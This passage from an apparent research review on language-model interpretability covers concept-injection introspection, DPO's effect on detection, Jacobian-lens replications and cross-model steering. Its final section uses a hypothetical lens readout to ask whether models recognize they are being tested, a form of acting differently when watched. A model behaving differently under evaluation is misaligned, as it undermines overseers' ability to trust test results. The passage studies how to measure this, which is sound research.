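Injecting opposite vectors also tests whether saying yes depends on a single direction. If it did, a vector that pushed the model toward yes would push it toward no when reversed. Macar and colleagues injected the difference between two concepts in both directions. For pairs of usually detected concepts, both versions triggered detection 23.3 percent of the time. Lindsey also found that reversed concept vectors worked about as well as the originals at a suitable strength. A single direction probably contributes to saying yes, but it can't be the whole mechanism.

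### A prompt that brings out detection

A model may still have information about an injected concept when its hit rate is low. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first part of a conversation. They removed the vector before asking about the injection, so any detection had to rely on what the model had stored from earlier tokens. They measured the probability of "yes" directly instead of sampling answers, and averaged it over nine concepts.

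With a plain description of the experiment, the probability that the model reported an injection was 0.3 percent after an injection and 0.2 percent without one. Adding the abstract of Lindsey's paper and a document explaining how earlier internal states can reach later computations raised these probabilities to 39.9 percent and 0.8 percent. The weights had not changed, so the model must already have had what it needed to tell the two cases apart.

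Logit lens results support this. After an injection, the probability of "yes" came close to 100 percent around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then dropped sharply in the last few layers. Someone who read only the final answers under the plain prompt would have reported that this model can't detect injections.

It isn't clear why the explanatory document works. Filler text of the same length did little when the experiment was described in the same way, but it raised balanced accuracy from 68 to 84 percent when the question was simply whether some concept seemed "particularly salient". On Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory document lowered balanced accuracy from 75 to 38 percent. The effect also isn't wholly specific to injections. The probability of "yes" changed by up to 26 points on trick questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, but barely changed on questions with obvious answers.

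### Does preference training create the ability or reveal it?

Macar and colleagues lean toward the view that later training created the detection mechanism they found in Gemma. The mechanism includes "gate" features that promote the answer "no" and become less active when an injection disturbs the activations. Ablating the top-ranked gates' response to an injection cut detection from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. In the base model, the most important gate responded much more weakly to injections. This weaker response and the base models' failure to distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one suggest that later training built the gates.

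The researchers found the gates with transcoders, which are relatives of sparse autoencoders that imitate an MLP using a few active features. They applied transcoders trained on the chat model to the base model as well, so a base model that did the same job with slightly different directions would appear to have weak gates. Ablating whole layers avoids this problem, and the base model still had no layer that stood out. But ablation can't reduce discrimination in a model that doesn't discriminate in the first place.

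The evidence that training can hide the ability to notice an injected concept comes mostly from chat models. Removing the direction associated with refusals from Gemma's activations raised the detection rate from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and the false alarm rate from 0 to 7.3 percent. Training a single added vector raised detection of new concepts by about 75 percentage points without adding false alarms. This second result is weaker evidence of a hidden ability because the vector was trained on 8,000 examples of the same task. Neither result, nor the Qwen prompt, shows what a model could do before preference training.

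In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) injected vectors into one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which one they had altered. The base model was right 89.6 percent of the time, against 11 percent by chance. Early in pretraining, a linear probe could already find the altered sentence 98 percent of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance. A probe can therefore detect the injection earlier in training than the model can report it, and both are possible before any preference training. The result depends on the set-up, since injecting at layer 6 instead of layer 0 lowered the base model's accuracy to 37.7 percent. Rubin and colleagues also point out that identifying which sentence was altered is a different task from saying whether any sentence was.

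DPO may then mostly add caution about saying yes. Fornasiere and colleagues found that DPO made OLMo more reluctant to report noise when it was uncertain, without making it less sensitive. Caution can change a score from negative to positive if injections make a model's inclination to say yes more variable. Suppose this inclination averages zero with or without an injection, but an injection raises its standard deviation from 1 to 2 because some concepts push toward yes and others toward no. The model says yes when the inclination exceeds a threshold.

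| Threshold | Hits | False alarms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 69% | 84% | −15 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 16% | 2% | +14 |

Only the threshold changes here, yet the scores look much like those for SFT, shuffled DPO and standard DPO. The real OLMo model's false alarm rate also fell from high to about zero with DPO. The difference between hits and false alarms can't rule out that DPO only moved a threshold, though these results don't prove that it did.

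Researchers could use the existing checkpoints to test whether DPO created this ability or revealed one that was already there. They would read the SFT model's logits for "yes" and "no", raise the threshold for "yes" until its false alarm rate matches the DPO model's, and compare how many injections each model detects. If the SFT model detects as many, DPO revealed the ability. If it detects almost none, the case that DPO created it becomes much stronger, particularly if the prompts that worked on Qwen don't help the SFT model either.

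## Checking whether a finding holds for other models and settings

OLMo, Gemma and Qwen differ in how they respond to injected concepts, so a researcher who had studied only one of them could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about the others. Most interpretability findings start out on one or two models. When researchers then say that a finding generalizes, they may mean any of four things:

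| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The method works on another model | Fit it again there and score it on the job it was designed for |
| Another model has the same feature | Look for it in that model's own activations, then check that changing it has the same effect on behaviour |
| Another model can use the same direction or circuit | Transfer it unchanged and compare it with a newly fitted one and a random one |
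| One method beats another on other models too | Tune both equally on each model and count how often the order stays the same |

One of these claims can be true when another is false. For example, if two models represent danger along unrelated directions, a researcher can find the feature in both but can't use one model's vector in the other.

### The J-lens on GPT-2

The Jacobian lens is a good test of whether a method transfers because many people have tried it since Anthropic introduced it on its Claude models. Neuronpedia's interactive web page *jacobian lens* offers ready-made lenses for 36 open models. The formula works on any standard transformer, but its readouts may not be better than the logit lens's.

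J-lenses seem to do worse than the comparison lens on GPT-2. An informal replication fitted J-lenses on 30 texts and scored both lenses on 60 prompts by how highly they ranked the model's top next-token prediction. The J-lens scored worse at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small. In GPT-2 medium it scored better at only 1 of 23 layers, by a single rank. Fitting on 150 texts didn't improve the results for GPT-2 small, so too little text is an unlikely explanation.

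The choice of score explains much of the GPT-2 result. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that on Claude Sonnet 4.5, too, the J-lens agreed less with the model's next-token predictions than the logit lens did through most of the network. Anthropic's researchers don't regard this as a defect, because they want the lens to show unspoken steps of reasoning, which it did better than the logit lens. The GPT-2 result therefore matches the original on the measurement they share. The replication didn't measure whether the J-lens finds unspoken steps in GPT-2.

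The J-lens's poor result on a second score is harder to dismiss, because the lens averages over effects on later positions and so might be expected to predict tokens further ahead well. On GPT-2 small, it gave the tokens one to five positions ahead log-probabilities about 8 to 9 units lower than the logit lens did, making them thousands of times less likely. On GPT-2 medium, the gap was 5.0 to 7.3 units. However, this score measures how well a lens predicts the words a model goes on to write, which are not the same as the steps it leaves unspoken.

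A lens can also get a good next-token score by guessing common words. One variant, which kept only the largest 1 percent of the entries in the J-lens matrix, came out ahead on this score at 7 of 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts, its top-ranked token was always one of nine generic filler tokens, a problem the scores alone would not have shown.

The replication also shows that a fitting choice can matter more on one model than on another. Excluding the first 32 tokens of each text from the average improved the J-lens's typical rank in early layers from 8,320 to 408, although it still performed worse in every comparison. A similar exclusion had made little difference on Sonnet 4.5.

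Another explanation is that the logit lens is unusually good on GPT-2. The paper that introduced the tuned lens noted that the logit lens does reasonably well on GPT-2, while *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites evidence that it fails entirely on other models, such as BLOOM and OPT. Outperforming the logit lens is therefore much harder on some models than on others. Fitting a J-lens on the smallest OPT model, which is about as large as GPT-2 small, would help to separate this explanation from model size.

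### Replications on Qwen and Gemma

The evidence for model size comes mainly from *JLence*, an independent reimplementation of the J-lens on two Qwen2.5 and two Gemma-2 models. It measured how often each lens's top token matched the model's own. In the middle layers of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the logit lens did about as well as the J-lens. At layer 19 of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the J-lens had a match rate of 0.107, compared with 0.027 for the logit lens. The J-lens also did better in the middle layers of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, but by a smaller margin.

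But the J-lens could also do well on the small Qwen model. When the model was asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, the J-lens ranked "Paris" between second and fourth at layers 7 to 13. The logit lens ranked it in the hundreds or thousands through the middle of the network. This is only one prompt, but it shows that the two lenses can tie on average text and still differ greatly on the kind of question the J-lens was built for.

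*JLence* reproduced five of six headline findings. The one that failed was selectivity, the finding that removing the lens's directions harms multi-step reasoning much more than automatic abilities such as fluent writing. These are the drops in performance on the 9-billion Gemma model, in percent:

| Directions removed | Multi-step reasoning | Automatic abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Main J-lens directions | 35.6 | 17.4 |
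| Random directions | 31.8 | 42.9 |

*JLence* counts this as a failure because removing random directions damaged reasoning about as much. That seems a little harsh, since removing the J-lens directions hurt reasoning twice as much as automatic abilities, while removing random ones did the reverse. The test also used a simpler method than Anthropic's for choosing directions, so it can't show that selectivity requires a larger model.

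Swapping a model's "France" direction for "China" should change its answers about France but not its answers about Germany. After the swap, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still named Germany's capital correctly. The swap disrupted that answer in the 1.5-billion Qwen model and changed it to Beijing in the 9-billion Gemma model. Size alone doesn't explain this result either, because the largest model did worse than the middle one.

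*A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* describes a replication on a larger model, Qwen 3.6 27B, with a lens fitted on 25 prompts. The tests on multilingual prompts and typing errors worked, and attempts to change what the model reported had a weak effect in the expected direction. The tests on poetry and arithmetic failed. The replicators had to write new test questions to suit Qwen's abilities, and they suggest that their own errors or the model's weaker abilities could explain the failures. A lens can't reveal a reasoning step that the model never takes, so a fair test should use only questions that the model answers correctly.

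A method may also need adjusting before it works on another model. According to Neuronpedia, swaps easily overshoot in smaller models and need fewer layers. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) tested the lens on two models that run the same layers several times. The standard fit, which maps every activation to the end of the last loop, gave unusable readouts on both. Mapping each activation to a nearer target fixed this, and changing activations along the resulting directions changed the models' answers as predicted. A failure with the original settings therefore doesn't show that the method can't work on a new model.

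### Three steering methods on many models

In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three older methods meant to improve a language model's answers without retraining it. They used up to 36 models from 14 families, far more models than the original studies used, ranging from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

One of the methods, DoLa, aims to make answers more factual. It uses the logit lens to read an earlier layer, then scores each token by how much its probability has grown since:

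score = log(probability at the final layer) − log(probability at the earlier layer)

The original study had tested DoLa only on the first generation of Llama models. The table gives the share of probability that a model puts on true answers in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions:

| Model | Without DoLa | With DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.37 | 0.52 |
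| Llama 3 8B | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.63 | 0.46 |

DoLa relies on the model's factual knowledge building up gradually over the layers. But Da Silva and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong answers tend to stay low and then rise sharply at the same layer, so subtracting an earlier layer's predictions, as DoLa does, does little to separate them.

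The other two methods are meant to replace the worked examples in a prompt with a vector. For a task such as naming a country's capital, a *function vector* is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts with examples. A *task vector* is a whole activation from such a prompt. Da Silva and colleagues inserted these vectors into prompts without examples and compared the models' accuracy with their accuracy when given five examples. The table shows the percentage of model–task combinations that passed each threshold.

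| Method | Over 50% of five-example accuracy | Over 90% | Over 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47 | 20 | 12 |
| Function vector, best settings | 76 | 52 | 28 |
| Task vector, best layer | 69 | 35 | 16 |

Searching for better settings more than doubled the share of combinations above 90 percent, so poor tuning caused many of the failures with default settings. But the search tried many settings on only 50 word pairs per task, and picking the best setting this way overstates how well a function vector would do on new words. Even with the best settings found, nearly half the combinations stayed below 90 percent.

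Da Silva and colleagues looked for a cause but found no clear link to the number of layers, the vocabulary size or other features of a model's design. The sudden rise in answer probabilities appeared early in OLMo's pretraining, which counts against their idea that a later training stage produces it. Function vectors worked better on average in models that had gone through post-training (the training that turns a base model into an assistant), while task vectors worked worse.

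Findings can depend on the task as well as the model. *Can one extract and inject task vectors in language models?* (2026) tested task vectors on Gemma-3 models with up to 4 billion parameters. The vectors recovered 74 to 115 percent of the performance on natural language tasks but only 15 to 28 percent on algorithmic ones.

A few successes are weak evidence that a method works generally. If a method works on all five of five randomly chosen models, the share of all models it works on could be as low as 55 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With 36 successes out of 36, this lower bound rises to 92 percent. Models from one family share much of their design and training data, so five Llama models are weaker evidence than five unrelated ones.

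Rankings of methods may not hold for other models and settings either. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) compared lenses, sparse autoencoders and probes as ways to make four models mention a topic. The logit lens generally did best, but the ten topics were words and names such as "coffee" and "San Francisco", which suit a tool with one direction for each vocabulary token. Ostrow and colleagues found that J-lens directions were more coherent than random ones in every model they tested. But on Qwen3-14B, after the first five directions, the directions along which activations vary most were just as strong in magnitude. Rankings also changed between OLMo and Gemma in the study of planted behaviours. Even if two methods are equally good, one of them will win on at least eight of ten models by chance about 11 percent of the time.

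### Shared features along different directions

Two models can represent the same concepts in different coordinates. Suppose one model has "dog" at (1, 0) and "cat" at (0.8, 0.6), and another has "dog" at (0, 1) and "cat" at (−0.6, 0.8). The cosine between the two concepts is 0.8 in both models, because the second arrangement is the first rotated by 90 degrees. But the first model's "dog" direction gives the second model's "dog" a score of 0 and its "cat" a score of −0.6. A researcher would have to rotate the direction by the same 90 degrees before using it in the second model.

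*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) finds roughly this relationship between real models. It compares the spaces that Jacobian lenses pick out in 23 models, using a score from 0 to 1 that measures how closely two models' patterns of similarities match, regardless of rotation. Across 207 pairs from different families, agreement in late layers rose by 0.052 for every tenfold increase in size, with most of the growth below about a billion parameters. This is good evidence that models share relationships between concepts, but it gives no reason to expect a vector from one model to work unchanged in another.

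A researcher can estimate the rotation from words whose directions she knows in both models. She then has to test it on other words, because a rotation in 4,000 dimensions has about 8 million adjustable numbers and can fit a short word list by chance. If it predicts their directions well, she can try it on the concept she cares about.

A feature found in one model can be hard to find in another when the tool depends on the model's vocabulary. In the replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, the J-lens showed Chinese tokens such as 什么意思 ("what meaning") at ambiguous sentences. Steering against these tokens made the model respond with nutritional advice to a pun about a boiled egg being "hard to beat". Another model might have the same feature but no single token for that phrase, so its J-lens couldn't be used to label the feature. A researcher could instead compute a direction from ambiguous and clear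 sentences, then check whether removing that direction also makes the model miss puns.

Any comparison between models needs a baseline from repeated runs on one model. Paulo and Belrose found that two sparse autoencoders trained on the same model shared only 42 percent of their features. If autoencoders from two different models shared 35 percent, most of the mismatch would probably come from the tool. Circuit comparisons need the same baseline, because circuits also vary between repeated searches on one model.

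### How post-training changes a readout

Ordinary training can change a readout even when nobody has planted a behaviour. Anthropic's researchers compared a post-trained Claude model with its base model on a prompt in which a user reports taking Tylenol and says the pain has gone. They read the lens before the user had finished the message:

| Dose in the prompt | Post-trained model | Base model |
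|---|---|---|
| 1,000 mg (standard) | safely, safe, maximum | pain, now, feels |
| 8,000 mg (dangerous) | unsafe, dangerous, WARNING | pain, now, feels |

Both models then gave similar answers. The same pattern appeared in small sets of prompts about bereavement and other hazards. Words such as "sorry" or "danger" reached the top of the post-trained model's readout while it was still reading the user's message, but they typically appeared in the base model's readout only once that model began to answer.

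In another test, the researchers told both models not to think about something while copying a sentence. The forbidden concept appeared in both readouts. Words beginning with "fail" appeared on 93 percent of trials in the post-trained model and 17 percent in the base model, and "damn" appeared on 82 and 30 percent, respectively. The researchers tentatively interpret these words as the model noticing its own failure, but say the words could also be a response to the instruction.

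Someone who studied only the base model would therefore miss much of what the lens shows in the assistant. But the readout depends on both the activations and the lens, and post-training can change both, since it can change the lens's average Jacobian. The contrast between the two doses in the post-trained model can't come from a change of lens, because the same lens was used for both. The lack of a contrast in the base model is harder to interpret, since that model might represent the danger along a direction that its lens doesn't pick up. Training a probe in each model to separate safe from dangerous doses would help settle whether the base model represents the danger.

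Researchers differ in whether they refit a lens after further training. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses a lens fitted on the base version of OLMo 3 7B for three later checkpoints. Szablewski and colleagues also kept the starting model's Jacobian but combined it with each trained model's unembedding. *Silent Dissent* (2026) refits the lens on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma and uses the base model's lens as a secondary check. *U-Space* (2026) describes the average Jacobian as specific to one checkpoint.

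Using both lenses on both models shows how much the choice matters. In this invented example, the numbers are the percentage of trials on which a warning word appears:

| Activations from | Base model's lens | Post-trained model's lens |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20 | 30 |
| Post-trained model | 70 | 80 |

Switching the activations adds 50 points with either lens, while switching the lens adds only 10, so most of the change comes from the activations.

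### Different algorithms for the same task

Training settings can also change how a network solves a problem, even when its answers stay the same. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed this with small networks that learned to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2.

Networks of both kinds place each number at an angle on a circle. The *Clock* algorithm adds the two angles, using products such as

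cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B

The *Pizza* algorithm averages the two points instead. Their midpoint lies on a line through the centre that identifies the sum, but its distance from the centre depends on how far apart the numbers are:

distance = |cos((A − B)/2)|

On a 12-hour clock, these pairs all add up to 8:

| Pair | Distance of the midpoint from the centre |
|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 1 |
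| 3 and 5 | 0.87 |
| 2 and 6 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 7 | 0 |

For 1 and 7, the midpoint is the centre of the circle, so it can't be used to work out the sum. Real Pizza networks avoid this problem by using several circles on which the numbers are spaced differently. Their confidence still varies with the distance between the two numbers, while a pure Clock network's doesn't, so a researcher can tell them apart by comparing their confidence on pairs with the same sum.

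Networks with standard attention tended to learn the Clock, while those whose attention always weighed both numbers equally tended to learn the Pizza. Changing a network's width or attention strength could change which algorithm it learned, and some networks used more than one at once. Equal accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a circuit found in one network also exists in another. Because these were tiny networks trained on an artificial task, these results show that such differences are possible, but not how common they are in language models.

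### Changing one thing at a time

A researcher who changes the text, the concepts and the model all at once can't tell which of them caused a different result. This order keeps them apart:

1. Save the model's activations and refit the tool several times on fresh data from the same source. The spread of the results is the noise floor.
2. Refit it several times on data from another source, and read the same saved activations.
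3. Go back to the original data and change the concepts. Try near-synonyms, which should give similar results, and unrelated words, which shouldn't.
4. Go back to the original concepts and change the model. Start with another checkpoint of the same model, then try another size from its family and finally another family.

Suppose a J-lens lists "fake" among its top ten tokens at 40 percent of positions in test transcripts and 10 percent in ordinary chats, a gap of 30 points. A researcher wants to know whether this shows that models recognize tests. Each row below changes one thing in the original setup and gives the range over several fits.

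| Change | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Fresh web text from the same source | 27 to 33 |
| Chats instead of web text for fitting | 16 to 20 |
| "Mock" instead of "fake" | 25 to 31 |
| Unrelated words that are equally common | −2 to 2 |
| Another model | 3 to 9 |

Refitting the lens on chats shrinks the gap between test transcripts and ordinary chats by far more than the noise floor can explain. The gap remains, but its size depends on the fitting text, so she shouldn't report 30 points as a property of the model. The result for "mock" suggests that the finding isn't specific to one word, and the unrelated words show that the lens isn't biased toward every common word in test transcripts.

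The drop to between 3 and 9 points could mean that the other model rarely recognizes tests, or that the lens works badly on it. To tell which, she can use questions with a known unspoken step that both models answer correctly. If the lens finds that step on 80 percent of questions in the first model and 75 percent in the second, the lens is probably fine and the models differ. If it finds the step on only 15 percent in the second, the small gap is very weak evidence about whether that model recognizes tests.

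She should also try the most plausible combination of changes, because two choices can interact. If the second model had much more chat training, a lens fitted on chats might suit it better. If that lens gives a gap of 24 points, the second model shows the effect, and the earlier result of 3 to 9 came from fitting the lens on the wrong text for that model.
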